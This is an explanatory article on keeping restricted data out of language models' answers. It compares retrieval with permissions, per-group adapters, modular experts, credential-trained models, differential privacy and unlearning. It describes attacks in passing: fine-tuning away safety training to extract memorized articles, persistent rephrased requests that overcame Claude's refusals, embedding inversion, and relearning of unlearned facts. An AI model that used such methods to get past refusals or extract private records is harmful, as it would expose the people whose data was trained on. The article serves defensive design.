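A company that tests its own model for memorized secrets can easily underestimate the risk. The standard test gives the model the words that preceded a secret in training and checks whether it continues correctly. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that this test usually understates memorization, and that supplying the first character of the secret can draw out much more. Users who can fine-tune a model can also extract more from it than users who can only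 query it. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to weaken its safety training, then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had already memorized.

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune them and make unlimited attempts to extract training data without leaving a trace in the company's logs. The weights therefore need at least as much protection as the most sensitive record the model learned from. If only six people may read the payroll, sixty engineers should not be able to copy a checkpoint trained on it, or the checkpoint's backups or compressed versions.

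### Fetching restricted documents when someone asks

The simplest remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves restricted documents out of training and supplies them to the model when a permitted user asks a question. Software splits the documents into passages and represents the meaning of each passage as an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. It stores the embeddings in a vector database, along with the permissions of the original documents. When Ana asks a question, the system computes an embedding for it, searches the passages she may read, and adds those with the closest embeddings to the model's prompt.

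Permissions then work much as they do on a file server. If an administrator removes Ana from a project, the system won't use that project's files to answer her next question. Deleting a document and its embeddings keeps it out of later answers, although copies may remain in chat histories and caches.

The search has to run with Ana's permissions. If it runs under a service account that can read everything, and the prompt tells the model what to withhold, keeping the payroll secret again depends on the model's behavior. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reveal more of the sensitive text in its prompt than the user should see. A document that Ana may read only in part therefore needs to be split before it reaches the model. An answer posted to a group chat should draw only on documents that everyone in the group may read.

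Retrieval supplies facts but is less useful for teaching a skill, such as writing code in a company's own programming language. Companies therefore often combine it with fine-tuning, which Bhatt and colleagues say makes leaks from the training data worse.

### Turning stored embeddings back into text

Attackers can partly reconstruct text from its embeddings, the lists of numbers stored in a vector database. A company that guards its documents carefully might therefore still expose their contents if it treats the database as harmless. In a method called vec2text, one model guesses the text behind an embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the wording. The attacker repeats this correction several times.

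In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used the method on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Training the two attack models took about two and a half days on five GPUs. The health prompts may have been easy to recover because many probably began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Passages in a company's database are usually much longer, and they did not test whether the attack recovers names or numbers. In the strongest earlier result they cite, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

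*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduces a newer attack that needs no separate training for each embedding model, and reports a leakage rate above 80% on emails from the energy company Enron.

One proposed defense multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This keeps searches accurate, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that an attacker can undo it by rescaling. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), but dividing each pair by its length, 5 or 35, gives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases. Adding random noise hinders vec2text more, but too much noise makes searches less accurate. It is safer to give each embedding the same encryption and permissions as the text it came from.

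### A separate adapter for each group

If a company wants to train on restricted data, it can train separate weights on each group's data. The base model stays fixed, each group gets its own LoRA adapter, and the server loads only the adapters that the user's login permits. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version that also handles deletion. To remove a document, the company retrains only the adapter trained on it.

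Overlapping rights complicate this. Suppose the company has three groups of files: engineering (E), payroll (P) and legal (L). Ana may use E, her manager E and P, a company lawyer P and L, and the chief executive all three. One adapter per group makes three. One for every possible combination makes seven:

E, P, L, EP, EL, PL, EPL.

In general, n groups have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten groups would need up to 1,023 adapters. Training would also take more compute, because each group's files belong to four of the seven combinations and the company would train on every file four times as often. It can skip combinations that nobody holds. In this example, only E, EP, PL and EPL have users, so four adapters would be enough until someone's rights change.

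In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to serve a user who belongs to two groups. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions from both groups' data, first with the right adapters and then with the wrong ones. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate it was with the right adapters on factual questions (SimpleQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

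| Method | Adapters trained for three groups | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average their effects | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| Merge the two adapters into one | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| Train one adapter on both groups' data | 7 | 59 | 31 |

The small gaps in the first two rows arise because separately trained adapters interfere with each other and give permitted users worse answers, not because data leaked. Each setting had only one training run. Jayaraman and colleagues say their methods don't scale beyond a handful of groups, because the model either loses accuracy or needs too much training.

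If no weights trained on payroll data are used to answer Ana, no prompt she writes can extract that data from the model. This holds as long as the login system identifies her correctly and nobody has saved a payroll file in the engineering folder. However, an adapter does not separate records within its group, so anyone allowed to use the payroll adapter can try to extract every salary in it.

### FlexOlmo and modules built into the model

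Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use much larger modules, which can learn more than a small adapter. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes the public part and trains a new "expert" beside it on private data. The owner shares the expert but not the data. The experts go into a single model, where a router chooses which experts process each token. Because the experts all learned to work alongside the same public part, they can work together without joint training. To withdraw its data, an owner has its expert removed.

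With seven experts on subjects such as news, code and mathematics, the model averaged 52.4 on a set of 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news but barely affected the other tasks. The seven experts add 30 billion parameters, or about 4.3 billion each. At two bytes per parameter, an expert for each new group would add nearly 9 gigabytes, while a LoRA adapter may take up less than 200 megabytes.

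Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training documents. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and made ten attempts per document. A model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and the combined FlexOlmo model reproduced 0.7%. The public model reproduced 0.1% without having seen the data, because some texts are predictable. A rate of 1.6% may be acceptable for textbooks, but with 10,000 patient records it would expose 160 patients. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to add differential privacy.

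A company could also build the modules in from the start of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this with GRAM, a method designed to restrict dangerous knowledge, such as virology, to approved users. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module. Turning on several modules at once did not make the model worse, so GRAM avoids the problem of interfering adapters. It also works better when labels are missing. When half of the training data had no labels, a model with its restricted modules switched off did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With LoRA adapters, or with filtering the labeled data out, the figure was 85%, so more of the restricted knowledge remained.

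GRAM is less suitable for keeping individual records secret. In the main experiments, half of the batches of restricted text also trained the shared core, which is active for all users. This is reasonable when the aim is to make a model bad at virology, but a payroll record that reaches the core could leak to any of them. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters.

### One model that responds to a credential

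Some researchers instead train a single model on all the data and teach it to answer according to the user's access rights. In *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a secret key in the prompt unlocks restricted knowledge, and the model is trained to decline requests for that knowledge without the key. In *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues), the system subtly changes each query to signal to the model whether the user is authorized. Both differ from the locked models described earlier, which work badly for everyone without the key.

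Controlling access through a model's activations is attractive because one model can apply many detailed rules. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's parameters is impractical because privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate from general ability. This is a good objection to splitting a model already trained on all the data, but it applies less to adapters, which keep the data separate from the start.

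Sun and colleagues adjust the model's internal numbers while it runs, using a small set of trained values for each permission level. On about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital system, with four roles and four permission levels for each, their method leaked restricted information in 0.0 to 2.5% of test cases. These are low rates for employees who ask ordinary questions, but someone looking for a secret can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed with probability

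1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a server can limit them. But the 258 altered requests that got a novel out of Claude show that simple persistence can overcome trained refusals. Jayaraman and colleagues also tested the simplest approach, stating the access rules in the prompt, and found it ineffective. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect access limits but fail on real data or detailed policies.

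Training a model to withhold restricted information from users who lack the right credentials probably won't stop determined prompting, because the information remains in weights that serve every user. It can still reduce accidental disclosure among people who are allowed to see most of the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

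Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in training. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose training without Ana's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that outputs her salary, perhaps by coincidence. With ε = 2, including her record can raise that chance to at most e² × 1% ≈ 7.4%, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1%, plus δ, and with ε = 10 the formula allows any probability up to 100%.

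To achieve this, the training program adds two operations to the ordinary training step. It shortens any record's contribution to the update that exceeds a fixed length, so no record can move the weights far. It then adds enough random noise to hide whether any one record contributed.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with 1 billion parameters, this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about 1 in 10 billion. The developers tested about a million samples from the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each, compared its output with the next 50, and detected no memorization. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with had memorized some text.

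The noise added during training made VaultGemma less accurate. It answered 11% of the questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Its developers estimated that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Noise does less harm when each update averages more records, so they used batches of about 518,000 sequences. A company with a small private dataset could not use batches that large.

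The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a sequence counts as a separate record. The training data could include a document up to seven times. For a secret that appears in seven sequences, the general bound rises to ε = 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, this bound is too loose to be a practical limit. A project name that appears in 500 engineering documents has even less protection.

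Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning does not protect text the model memorized earlier, and it can even appear to increase leakage. On a small set of pathology records, *Unintended Memorization* found that more sensitive details came out after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the noise added for privacy made the model less coherent.

Differential privacy is also a poor substitute for permissions because it treats all users alike. If it stops Ana from learning a salary, it also stops the payroll clerk. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it as access control because, in their view, access control must be all or nothing, and differential privacy only limits probabilities. It works better as an addition to separate modules, where it can protect individual patients or employees from other people in the same group.

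### Removing data afterwards

When a license expires or an employee demands deletion, the developer may need to remove data from a model that has already learned it. Retraining without the data is the reliable method, but it can cost as much as the original training. Developers can instead try to get a similar result through unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights, for example by training the model to give uncertain answers about the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities.

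An unlearned model often passes a simple test because it no longer answers direct questions, but it does worse on stronger tests. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompts. Fine-tuning is even more effective. In one test, researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and checked whether unrelated ones came back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that the recovery rates in that work were above 88%. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 512 text sequences mostly reversed the unlearning method they tested.

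These results suggest that unlearning usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise reports that unlearning is about as easy to undo as safety training. Newer methods may do better. *KUDA* (2026) resisted a prompting attack and an attempt to recover knowledge by rounding the weights to fewer bits. But the three attacks it was reported to be tested against did not include fine-tuning, which has defeated many earlier methods.

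Unlearning may be good enough for a hosted model if users can only query it and an occasional leak would do little harm. It is a weak basis for publishing the weights or for telling someone that their data is gone.

### Which methods give a guarantee?

| Method | What it guarantees if set up correctly | How to delete a record later |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with the user's permissions | The model receives no passage that the user may not read | Delete the passage and its embedding |
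| Adapter or expert for each group | No weights trained on other groups' data affect the answer | Retrain the modules that used it |
| Credential-trained model | Nothing; leaks become less likely | Retrain the model |
| Differential privacy | A limit on each record's influence, for all users | Retrain the model |
| Unlearning | Nothing; leaks become less likely | Adjust the weights, perhaps reversibly |

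GRAM belongs with the methods that only make leaks less likely, as long as restricted text also trains its shared core.

For the company in the example, payroll data should stay out of training. Salaries change, each employee may see only their own, and a database can return the exact figure. The engineering files are better suited to an adapter, because the whole group may read them and the model can learn the company's programming style from them. The legal files probably belong in retrieval, since access to them often changes from case to case. The company then needs one adapter instead of seven.
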